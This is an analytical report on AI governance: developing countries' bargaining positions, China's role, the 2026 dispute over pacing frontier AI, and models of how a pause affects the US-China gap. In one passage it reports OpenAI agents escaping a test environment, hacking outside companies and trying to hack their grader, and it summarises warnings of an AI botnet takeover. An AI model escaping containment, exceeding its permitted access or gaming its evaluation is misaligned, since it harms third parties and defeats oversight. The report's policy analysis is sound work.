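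Dar's condition is about how a limit is designed, and he did not name a sum of money or an amount of compute. A cap on the largest training runs might satisfy it if other countries could still buy ordinary chips and use existing models, but a cap that restricted chip purchases by everyone outside a small group would not. India made a similar distinction in 1967 between nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear technology.

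The Congolese, South African and Bangladeshi governments asked for capacity, a role in the rules, or both. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, none of them offered to accept restraint in return or threatened to refuse it. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, came nearer to a warning when she said at the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Her complaint is about exclusion, and a place in the negotiations could meet it without any money.

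Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, did more than ask for help: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He was disputing how dangerous AI is compared with what a poor country might gain from it, so a better offer of funding would not necessarily answer his objection. President Milei of Argentina objected to governments limiting what people may create, and would presumably say the same if Argentina led the field.

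India is the least certain case. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop "its own models" according to its own goals. That position is compatible with a frontier limit as long as India only wants models well below the frontier, but it would become an objection if India wanted to compete at the top and a limit had stopped it.

### Why the condition is weak

Developing countries' weak bargaining position helps explain why so few made AI capacity an explicit condition for accepting limits. China and India had leverage when they refused the first ozone treaty because their future production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have ruined it. The United States and China account for about 90 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, so if they agreed to limit the largest AI training runs, a refusal by Nigeria would do little damage.

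The Congolese and South African governments appear to be seeking leverage from their minerals. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which its prime minister mentioned in her speech. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers before it hurt AI companies.

Data centres may give some countries more bargaining power. Developers facing a limit at home would have a reason to train their models abroad, much as a steelmaker could have escaped the Kyoto limits by moving to China. US officials already worry about Chinese companies doing this in Southeast Asia. A serious treaty would therefore need the consent of countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, and of Gulf states with cheap energy, and they could ask for something in return. "AI nascent" states would have much less leverage, because their electricity is too unreliable for anyone to move a large training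 run there.

### Developing countries that want stricter rules

A country that builds no frontier models gives up little by limiting them and may still suffer if they go wrong. It would be in much the same position as small island states in the climate talks, which wanted deep emissions cuts partly because they emitted so little themselves. Several developing countries have made similar arguments, though more often about particular uses of AI than about frontier models.

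Weapons are the clearest example of developing countries seeking limits on AI while opposing a monopoly over it. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited". In the same speech, he said that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). These positions are consistent because Pakistan has a well-armed neighbour with a much larger technology industry, and an equal ban on such weapons would probably leave it safer than an open race.

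The G77 also wants attention to harms that developing countries already bear. Its statements mention the energy and water that data centres use, and the mining of critical minerals, much of which takes place in the Global South. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (May 2026), the group also worried about unemployment in countries with little social protection. An American office worker who loses a job to software can usually claim unemployment benefit, but a call-centre worker in Manila or Nairobi may not be able to.

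The two civil society networks are more hostile to the industry, and accuse American and Chinese corporations alike of consolidating "the neocolonial structures of development". They see the current course of AI as colonial, so they have little reason to ask for a larger share of it.

The UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, whereas most other types ranked safety first. This does not establish that developing countries put capacity ahead of safety. The reported result combines all governments, so it does not show whether poor countries differed from rich ones, and a government can rank capacity first because it expects others to look after safety.

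### How far China's interests coincide with theirs

China negotiates alongside the G77. Both oppose unilateral restrictions on technology and want more states to have a say than the G7 would include. The principles of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative are similar to G77 positions. Guterres called the new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

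China, however, is part of the concentration that the other countries complain about. Its 15 percent share of top supercomputing power is larger than the combined share of all other countries except the United States. In a May 2026 statement, the G77 criticised the small number of countries and corporations that control AI, "mainly from the North". That phrase leaves China out, at least geographically. The civil society networks, which don't need Beijing's agreement on their texts, named Chinese companies as well as American ones.

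China and countries such as Ethiopia also want different things from a limit. China is close enough to the frontier to care whether a treaty would let it catch up with the United States. A common ceiling at the American level would give China room to grow but would do almost nothing for Ethiopia, which needs electricity and trained people first. If the United States and China agreed on a cut-off date that let both keep their frontier models, China would be in the privileged group, as it is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping would then apply to China as well.

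China and the G77 also differ over institutions. The G77 said in Geneva that the UN "remains the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. China's Shanghai-based organisation is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes. China can reasonably reply that UN talks move slowly and that any state may join its body. But a small country that sends two diplomats to Geneva now has another set of meetings to attend.

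Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several specialists thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. The specialists also said that few African countries had joined. This is a little unfair, since ten did, which is less than a fifth of the continent's countries but about a third of the founders. The criticism about commitments is stronger, because the most concrete promise that accompanied the launch, Xi's training places, came from China rather than from the organisation.

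China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been more useful to developing countries than its diplomacy, but their release depends on commercial decisions. The same specialists noticed that Chinese developers, under pressure to earn money, were moving towards a mix of open and staged releases. A ministry that built its health service on a free Chinese model could find that the next version was late or no longer free. Chatham House describes developing countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

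Some governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. The United States leads a supply-chain group for chips, AI and minerals called Pax Silica, which Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined in June 2026. Kazakhstan also joined, and three weeks later it became a founding member of China's organisation. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai to praise China's leadership.

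## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Most developing countries had no frontier AI of their own, so they could only comment on proposals to slow it. China did have frontier AI, and in 2026 Americans in the industry began to argue for a slowdown that would eventually have to include China.

### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of fast development, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development"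 so that society could prepare.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories a few days later at 1,324. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the rival company Safe Superintelligence.

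The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that ever became necessary, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Having that option would not in itself freeze the gap between states, so a trailing state had little to object to at this stage.

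The companies had a reason to involve the government, since each might be willing to slow down if all the others did, but none wanted to do so alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Congress could solve it among American companies with a law that bound them all, but nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China, so a slowdown that covered both would need China's consent.

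### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) describes Amodei's September essay as a reversal of that view.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers)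 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

By "pacing" he does not mean that companies should stop training models. They would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

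1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
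3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Puel notes that no AI company had previously committed to such measures without waiting for the others, but calls them modest. That seems fair, since letting evaluators in does not by itself slow anything down.

Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over Chinese projects (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He warned that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and either run the safety risks that American companies were carefully preventing or, if they avoided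 those, put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

Amodei therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Shultz adds that Amodei wanted action against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. Amodei expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

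The restrictions on China and the slowdown are parts of one plan. If American companies may slow only by as much as they are ahead, restrictions that lengthen their lead let them slow more. China would bear much of the burden, because it would lose progress without having agreed to anything. It would then enter the international negotiation, the plan's third step, from further behind.

### Who replied in China

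The foreign ministry's reply most clearly commits the Chinese government. Asked about the essay at a regular press conference on 14 September, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. He rebuked Amodei but did not refuse to discuss limits.

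The commerce ministry may not have been talking about the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI, and mocks the ministry for treating a personal blog post as White House policy. ABC News connects the ministry's remarks to a dispute over distillation. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) also ties the ministry's statement to distillation. This account seems more likely, since a commerce ministry has more reason to answer three government agencies than to answer a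 chief executive.

The most hostile replies appeared in the Global Times. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The paper interviewed researchers over the following days. A state-run newspaper is unlikely to quote experts who contradict the government on such a subject, but their comments do not bind the government.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read post on his personal blog on 13 September that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zhang (2026) translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist work within six months or a year, and said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He wanted the best models to be open and cheap for everyone. He objected to a few companies having power over the rest of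 the world, so an American who could not afford those models could make the same complaint.

### What the Chinese critics argued

Several of the researchers said the slowdown was a commercial tactic. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, told the Global Times that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open models and wanted to protect itself. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought AI companies gain from making their products sound dangerous. He said that a company whose technology will supposedly decide national security becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, called talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

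Some Americans were just as suspicious. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, so the commercial motive is easy to believe, especially for the measures against Chinese competitors. That motive explains the July letter less well, because the signatories worked for competing companies and the hacking that preceded the letter was real.

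Ma Jihua told Qi that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma may be right about how companies will behave, but that is not what Anthropic had proposed. According to a Fudan University analysis of an earlier Anthropic report, the company envisaged a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. So at least some Chinese specialists understood that the leader was supposed to stop too.

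Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology observer, made a better argument when he pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while trying to slow China down with restrictions on chips, computing power and models. His argument doesn't require guessing at motives, because the essay contains both proposals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem in ABC News, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's compute.

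Amodei's defenders could answer that the United States and the Soviet Union denied each other military technology throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties. But the Soviet Union could build all the missiles a treaty allowed without American parts, whereas China would need foreign chips to fill an AI quota.

Other critics put development first. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan, came closest to stating the general objection when he said that governments should not use AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages or hold back other countries' development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Ma said in the same article that the United States would not constrain China's progress. Relaxing the chip controls would not fully answer Xin's argument, because it also applies to an equal limit that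 stopped both countries where they stood.

The Chinese government's approach is to regulate particular risks. In its 2023 governance initiative, it called for testing based on levels of risk, and in a September article, the state security minister called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI dangers. Under such rules, a government restricts the systems it considers dangerous and lets the rest develop.

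This is closer to Amodei's plan than either side's language suggests. He too would let training continue while companies and outside evaluators made sure each model was safe. Rules aimed at risky systems could also suit a trailing state. OpenAI said on 1 September that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own framework. A rule that halted work at that level until the developer had proved its safeguards would have worked much like a common ceiling, stopping OpenAI while letting developers below the level continue.

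Risk-based rules are weaker against the danger that worried Amodei most, AI systems building their own successors. The speed of development would then be part of the risk. By the time a regulator decides that a model is dangerous, the company may already have a more capable one.

### The American objections

American politicians rejected the slowdown because they thought it would help China. On 13 September Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who described scenarios that would not happen. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson accepted a need for guardrails but said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. He called losing the American edge a national security threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they made, but also thought it important to stay ahead. Leavy (2026)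 makes the same objection in the title of a commentary, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei says he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world. But Amodei was willing to use some of the American lead to buy time for safety work, and to extend it again through export restrictions, while Johnson did not want to risk the lead.

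The experts in the Global Times were right that Amodei and the politicians both wanted the United States to stay ahead. Their further claim, that calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both ways of containing China, is harder to test, because almost nothing Americans say about the pace of AI could count against it. Relaxing the chip controls would be evidence against it, but few people in Washington were proposing that.

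Trump's remark also gave China a reason to object to limits that would freeze the existing gap, since a Chinese official who believed that whoever wins at AI wins overall could hardly agree to stay in second place.

Bauschard doubts that a lead is worth so much. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores but behind in factories, energy or trained engineers, and even AI-driven drones need minerals, components and people to organise them. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its time to act is running out, and cites a 2025 report that raised the possibility of Beijing acting against Taiwan or the American AI industry before the lead became permanent. This is a speculative risk of deliberately widening the lead, and Amodei's critics in Congress did not mention it.

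Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers one answer to the politicians, arguing that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack argues matters more than a few months of research. (The UN panel's figures for the largest supercomputers imply a ratio of five to one.) Parrack expects compute to become more valuable as AI improves, because it can run more AI researchers and workers at once. That might reassure Johnson, but it would give Beijing another reason to distrust a limit that slowed new models without restricting each country's stock of chips.

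### Why each side expects to lose

American and Chinese critics are mostly criticizing different arrangements. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States, and each country normally makes one month of progress every month. The table uses invented speeds to show the gap, in months of progress at the normal rate, after a year in which American companies slow to half speed.

| What China does | American progress | Chinese progress | Gap after a year |
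|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Promises half speed but cheats | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Keeps to half speed | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agrees to half speed, but tighter chip controls hold it to a quarter | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Johnson seems to be thinking of the first row. Amodei worried about it too, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. Xiang objects to the last row, in which China accepts a slowdown and then falls further behind because of restrictions it never agreed to.

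In the third row, the gap is the same as if neither country had slowed down. As with any freeze, China loses only if it would otherwise have caught up.

Better verification would help with the American objection, and looser chip controls would help with the Chinese one. But looser controls would also let China gain more by cheating, because it would have more chips to cheat with. The United States would therefore want stricter inspections if it sold China chips than if it did not.

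### Would China gain by slowing others?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that American negotiators will have to address China's objection, since China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue instead that a trailing state gains from slowing others and would cheat on a deal. If they are right, the United States should worry more about China signing a deal than refusing one.

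China would have a real incentive to cheat, since in the table cheating cuts its lag from seven months to four. But the United States would also be tempted to cheat to protect its lead, and the argument works only if China could hide enough computing power to make a difference while the United States kept its promise.

China's behaviour in September does not fit this reading very well. Amodei's first two steps would have slowed American companies without requiring anything from China. A government that mainly wanted the Americans to slow down might have encouraged those steps, but the Chinese government's newspaper ridiculed the idea.

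This is weak evidence, though. The essay also asked for tougher restrictions on China, which gave Chinese commentators a reason to attack it whatever they thought of pacing. Praise from Beijing would also have made a slowdown harder to defend in Washington, so the Chinese government might have kept quiet even if it liked the idea. The proposal came from a company and the US government opposed it, so China was not turning down an actual offer.

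China's priorities in a real negotiation would be more informative. A government that feared a frozen gap would focus on the quotas and on access to chips, and might accept strict inspections in return for a ceiling it could reach. One that planned to cheat would care less about the quotas and would try to weaken the inspections. Japan's navy argued for years in the 1920s and 1930s over whether its limit should be 60 or 70 percent of the American one, which suggests that it expected the numbers to matter.

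China might resist inspections under either explanation, because even an honest government would have reason to worry about what foreign inspectors might learn in its data centres. Its response to less intrusive checks would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it rejected every method that could detect a large hidden training run, including those that revealed little else, Dodge and Hochberg's reading would become more convincing.

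Private records, like the one of Chen Yi's conversation about the test ban in 1963, would be the best evidence of Beijing's motives. Historians may eventually find similar records about AI, but a negotiator will need to decide long before then. The conduct of Chinese regulators is easier to observe. If they slowed their own leading developers for safety reasons, that would suggest Beijing takes the danger seriously enough to want a limit to work.

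### The September summit

Trump and Xi had planned to discuss AI governance at their September summit, less than two weeks after the essay. The summit produced talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents.

An incident channel is much easier to accept than a pacing agreement, because it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like and so doesn't stop the trailing state from catching up. It could still be useful if agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese company's computers. Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate American attack, and an early explanation would help both governments.

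Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz objected, with some reason, to the word "even". But such a ban would avoid the objection that limits freeze an existing gap, because neither country expects to gain an advantage from bioterrorism.

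## What a pause would do to the gap

What China would lose from a pause depends partly on how far behind it is. Researchers' estimates of the gap range from two to ten months.

### How far behind is China?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' own services. Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general benchmarks. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grew even though Kimi had not got worse, because a lag measured this way increases by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Two governments could therefore quote accurate figures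 that differ by a month.

The measured lag also depends on the method of comparison. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in steps, so an analyst has to compare a trailing model with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve through all of them. Raschka compares it with the one above, which tends to shorten the lag. The count also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released.

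The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its newer figures compare open-weight with closed models, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on general benchmarks in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026.

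Two government bodies have also tested Chinese models on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, assessed one of the two, GLM-5.2, and found it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

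The longer lags may be partly because developers can prepare for some tests better than for others. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. If Chinese developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not, the short lags on general benchmarks understate how far behind those models are.

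Differences in scores look even smaller. The 2.7 percent that Qi cited comes from Stanford's AI Index, which described the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another index in October, behind only one model, which scored 58. But a few percent can represent several months of work, and the first American company to do that work can use the better model in the meantime.

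The gap in compute is much wider. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent of the computing power but about 18 percent of the chips, so the average AI chip in China must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect after four years of export controls.

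Chinese estimates can be far more favorable to China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that China had 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li 2026). Wu seems to have included all kinds of computing, most of which is no use for training a frontier model. Epoch's figures have a weakness too, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes its chip database as an estimate of where chips are. A chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents would presumably not count as Chinese.

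The naval negotiators of 1921 at least had a common unit, tonnage, for comparing fleets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that states will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. States negotiating a treaty to preserve "the present gap" would first have to agree on what that gap is.

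### How a follower catches up

A country that has a seventh of the leader's compute and stays within a few months of it is probably learning a good deal from the leader's work. The economist Li Gan built a model around this idea in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. Diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader, closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month. The catch-up time follows in three steps:

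1. While both countries are working, the follower advances by *a* + δ*G* a month. If it is just keeping pace, its lead time (how many months it is behind) is *G* / (*a* + δ*G*).
2. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. The follower's own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it contributes less and less.
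3. The gap reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*) / δ months, where *u* = δ*G* / *a*. The number *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research on the day the leader stops.

Gan estimates *u* from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months. The ratio of catch-up time to lead, (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, is therefore 12 / 6 = 2, which makes *u* about 3.9 (4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9 = 2.0). At that value, diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt (3.9 / 4.9) and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month (1.59 / 12).

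The table applies these values, with the gap in months of the leader's normal progress.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0 |

The follower gains 2.5 months' worth of progress in the first quarter of the year and only 0.7 in the last, because by then it has little left to copy and has to do most of the work itself.

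With the same *u*, catch-up always takes twice as long as the lead. Raschka's figure of about three months would give a catch-up time of about six months, and Epoch's older average of seven months would give 14. An American government deciding how long it could pause without being caught would therefore care a great deal about which measure was right.

The 80 percent is an inference from two assumed numbers, and it may be too high for China. Gan also runs a fuller version in which compute grows and better models speed up research. In that version, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch estimates that China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's research should be about 37 percent as fast. The follower catches up in 9.1 months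 if its research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, and in 7.6 months if it is 42 percent as fast. China might then need about eight months rather than 12, if its developers use their chips as well as American developers do and devote the same share of them to research.

### When only the leader pauses

American politicians worry most about a pause that China does not join. In the model, a follower that depends on copying slows down as it catches up, which gives them some reason to worry less.

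A slowdown to half speed would also shrink the lead by less than simple subtraction suggests. With the values in the table above, about three months of a six-month lead would remain after a year, instead of none. The leader would keep some lead as long as it advanced at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, which is about a fifth of normal American speed in this example. If China depends less on diffusion than Gan supposes, that minimum speed is higher.

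A trailing state that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's cases, both countries agree to a three-year pause, and the follower breaks it on the first day and overtakes the leader after a year. But the leader's compute keeps growing during the pause, and after restarting on schedule, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A trailing state that kept working while the leader paused might therefore lead for only two or three years, though that could be long enough to matter if it used its better models for military purposes.

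### When both pause

In a mutual pause, both countries stop research that would make their models more capable, and the follower also has to stop adopting the leader's improvements. Safety research continues. The capability gap stays the same, so a Chinese official would be right to call the pause a full freeze.

The benefit of a mutual pause is that it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. Gan simulates the risk of catastrophe using pessimistic inputs, also from the AI Futures Project. If both countries race, the risk is 80 percent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent. These results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption,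 the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent, because the follower finishes its own AI with weaker safety research.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, which leaves less time to detect a secret project the later it starts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, close to the seven months that Emberson estimates for the world as a whole in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Research speed then doubles every year. A secret project that the follower began after two years would start from the same point as one begun on the first day, but its own research would be four times as fast. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started the project at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond.

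Growing compute also makes the frozen gap harder to describe. After a two-year pause, the leader would need 1.2 months to repeat the work that had put it six months ahead. The follower's models would be exactly as far behind in capability as before, but the gap would be much smaller when measured in months of the leader's work.

### What chip controls would change

Gan's figures of 12, 8.6 and 5.7 months apply if both countries' compute grows at the same rate, which American chip controls are meant to prevent. Gan reports that halving the growth of the follower's research speed would raise the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 13.3 months. The other figures in the last two rows are this report's calculations from Gan's equation.

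| Growth of the follower's research speed | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Half the leader's | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| None | about 15 | about 15 | about 15 |

The controls make little difference at the start, because the follower does most of its early catching up by diffusion. (Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at American companies, would raise the catch-up time to 14.9 months.) But after two years the controls give the United States nearly four extra months to detect cheating, so Washington would have a respectable reason to keep them during a pause.

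A pause in model development would leave China much further behind in the compute it needs to improve its models once the pause ended. If American compute doubled every six months and Chinese compute every 12, then over a two-year pause American compute would grow 16-fold and Chinese compute fourfold, widening a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 to nearly 29 to 1. Xiang Ligang's complaint that Amodei wanted China to accept both pacing and chip restrictions is strongest on this point.

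Relaxing the controls would require stricter inspections. In Gan's extreme case, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Is less danger worth less control?

A trailing state might accept a worse position if the pause made catastrophe much less likely. The last of the objection's four premises concerns this trade-off, and Gan's payoffs offer a way to quantify it.

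Each country values survival at 1, and full control over how AI shapes the world at a further 4. The two countries divide that control between them, and a catastrophe destroys everything. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent in a race and 10 percent under a pause, milder than in the simulations. For a country that expects half of the control, the payoffs are:

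- Race: (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 4 × 0.5) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Pause: (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 4 × 0.5) − 0.2 = 2.5

The pause looks like an excellent bargain in a comparison that gives the country half of the control in both lines. Gan also tries unequal shares. If the leader expects 60 percent, for example, an agreement holds for only 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the follower gains less from it and is more tempted to cheat. But each country's share is still the same in a race and under a pause, whereas the trailing state's objection is that a pause would leave it with less control than it could have won by racing.

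The calculation that follows is this report's own and relaxes that assumption. Suppose the country expects half of the control in a race but only a share *k* under a pause, and leave out the cost of monitoring. It breaks even when the two payoffs are equal:

- 0.9 × (1 + 4*k*) − 0.2 = 1.0
- 3.6*k* = 0.3
- *k* = 0.083

With these values, a country gains from the pause if it keeps more than about 8 percent of the control, so it could give up five sixths of the share it expected and still benefit.

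The result depends heavily on how dangerous a race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a risk of 15 percent. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.75, so 3.6*k* has to reach 1.05, which means the country must keep about 29 percent.

It also depends on how well the country expects to do in a race. The next table gives the smallest share the country must keep for the pause to be worthwhile.

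| Share of control expected in a race | Race risk 40% | Race risk 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 70% | 22% | 48% |

A government that expects to lose the race and thinks it very dangerous should accept a pause even if the pause leaves it with no control, while one that expects to win and thinks the danger modest would need to keep nearly half the control for a pause to be worth accepting. The Chinese executives who saw only a slim chance of catching up in January 2026 would be near the top of the table. Ma Jihua, who thought in September that the Americans were losing their lead, would be nearer the bottom.

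The 8 percent looks better than it should, partly because much of the gain comes from Gan's assumption that pausing is cheaper than racing. Without that saving, the break-even share rises from 8 to 25 percent at the higher risk, and from 29 to 46 percent at the lower one. A government that sees AI as a source of economic growth might well think that pausing is the more expensive choice.

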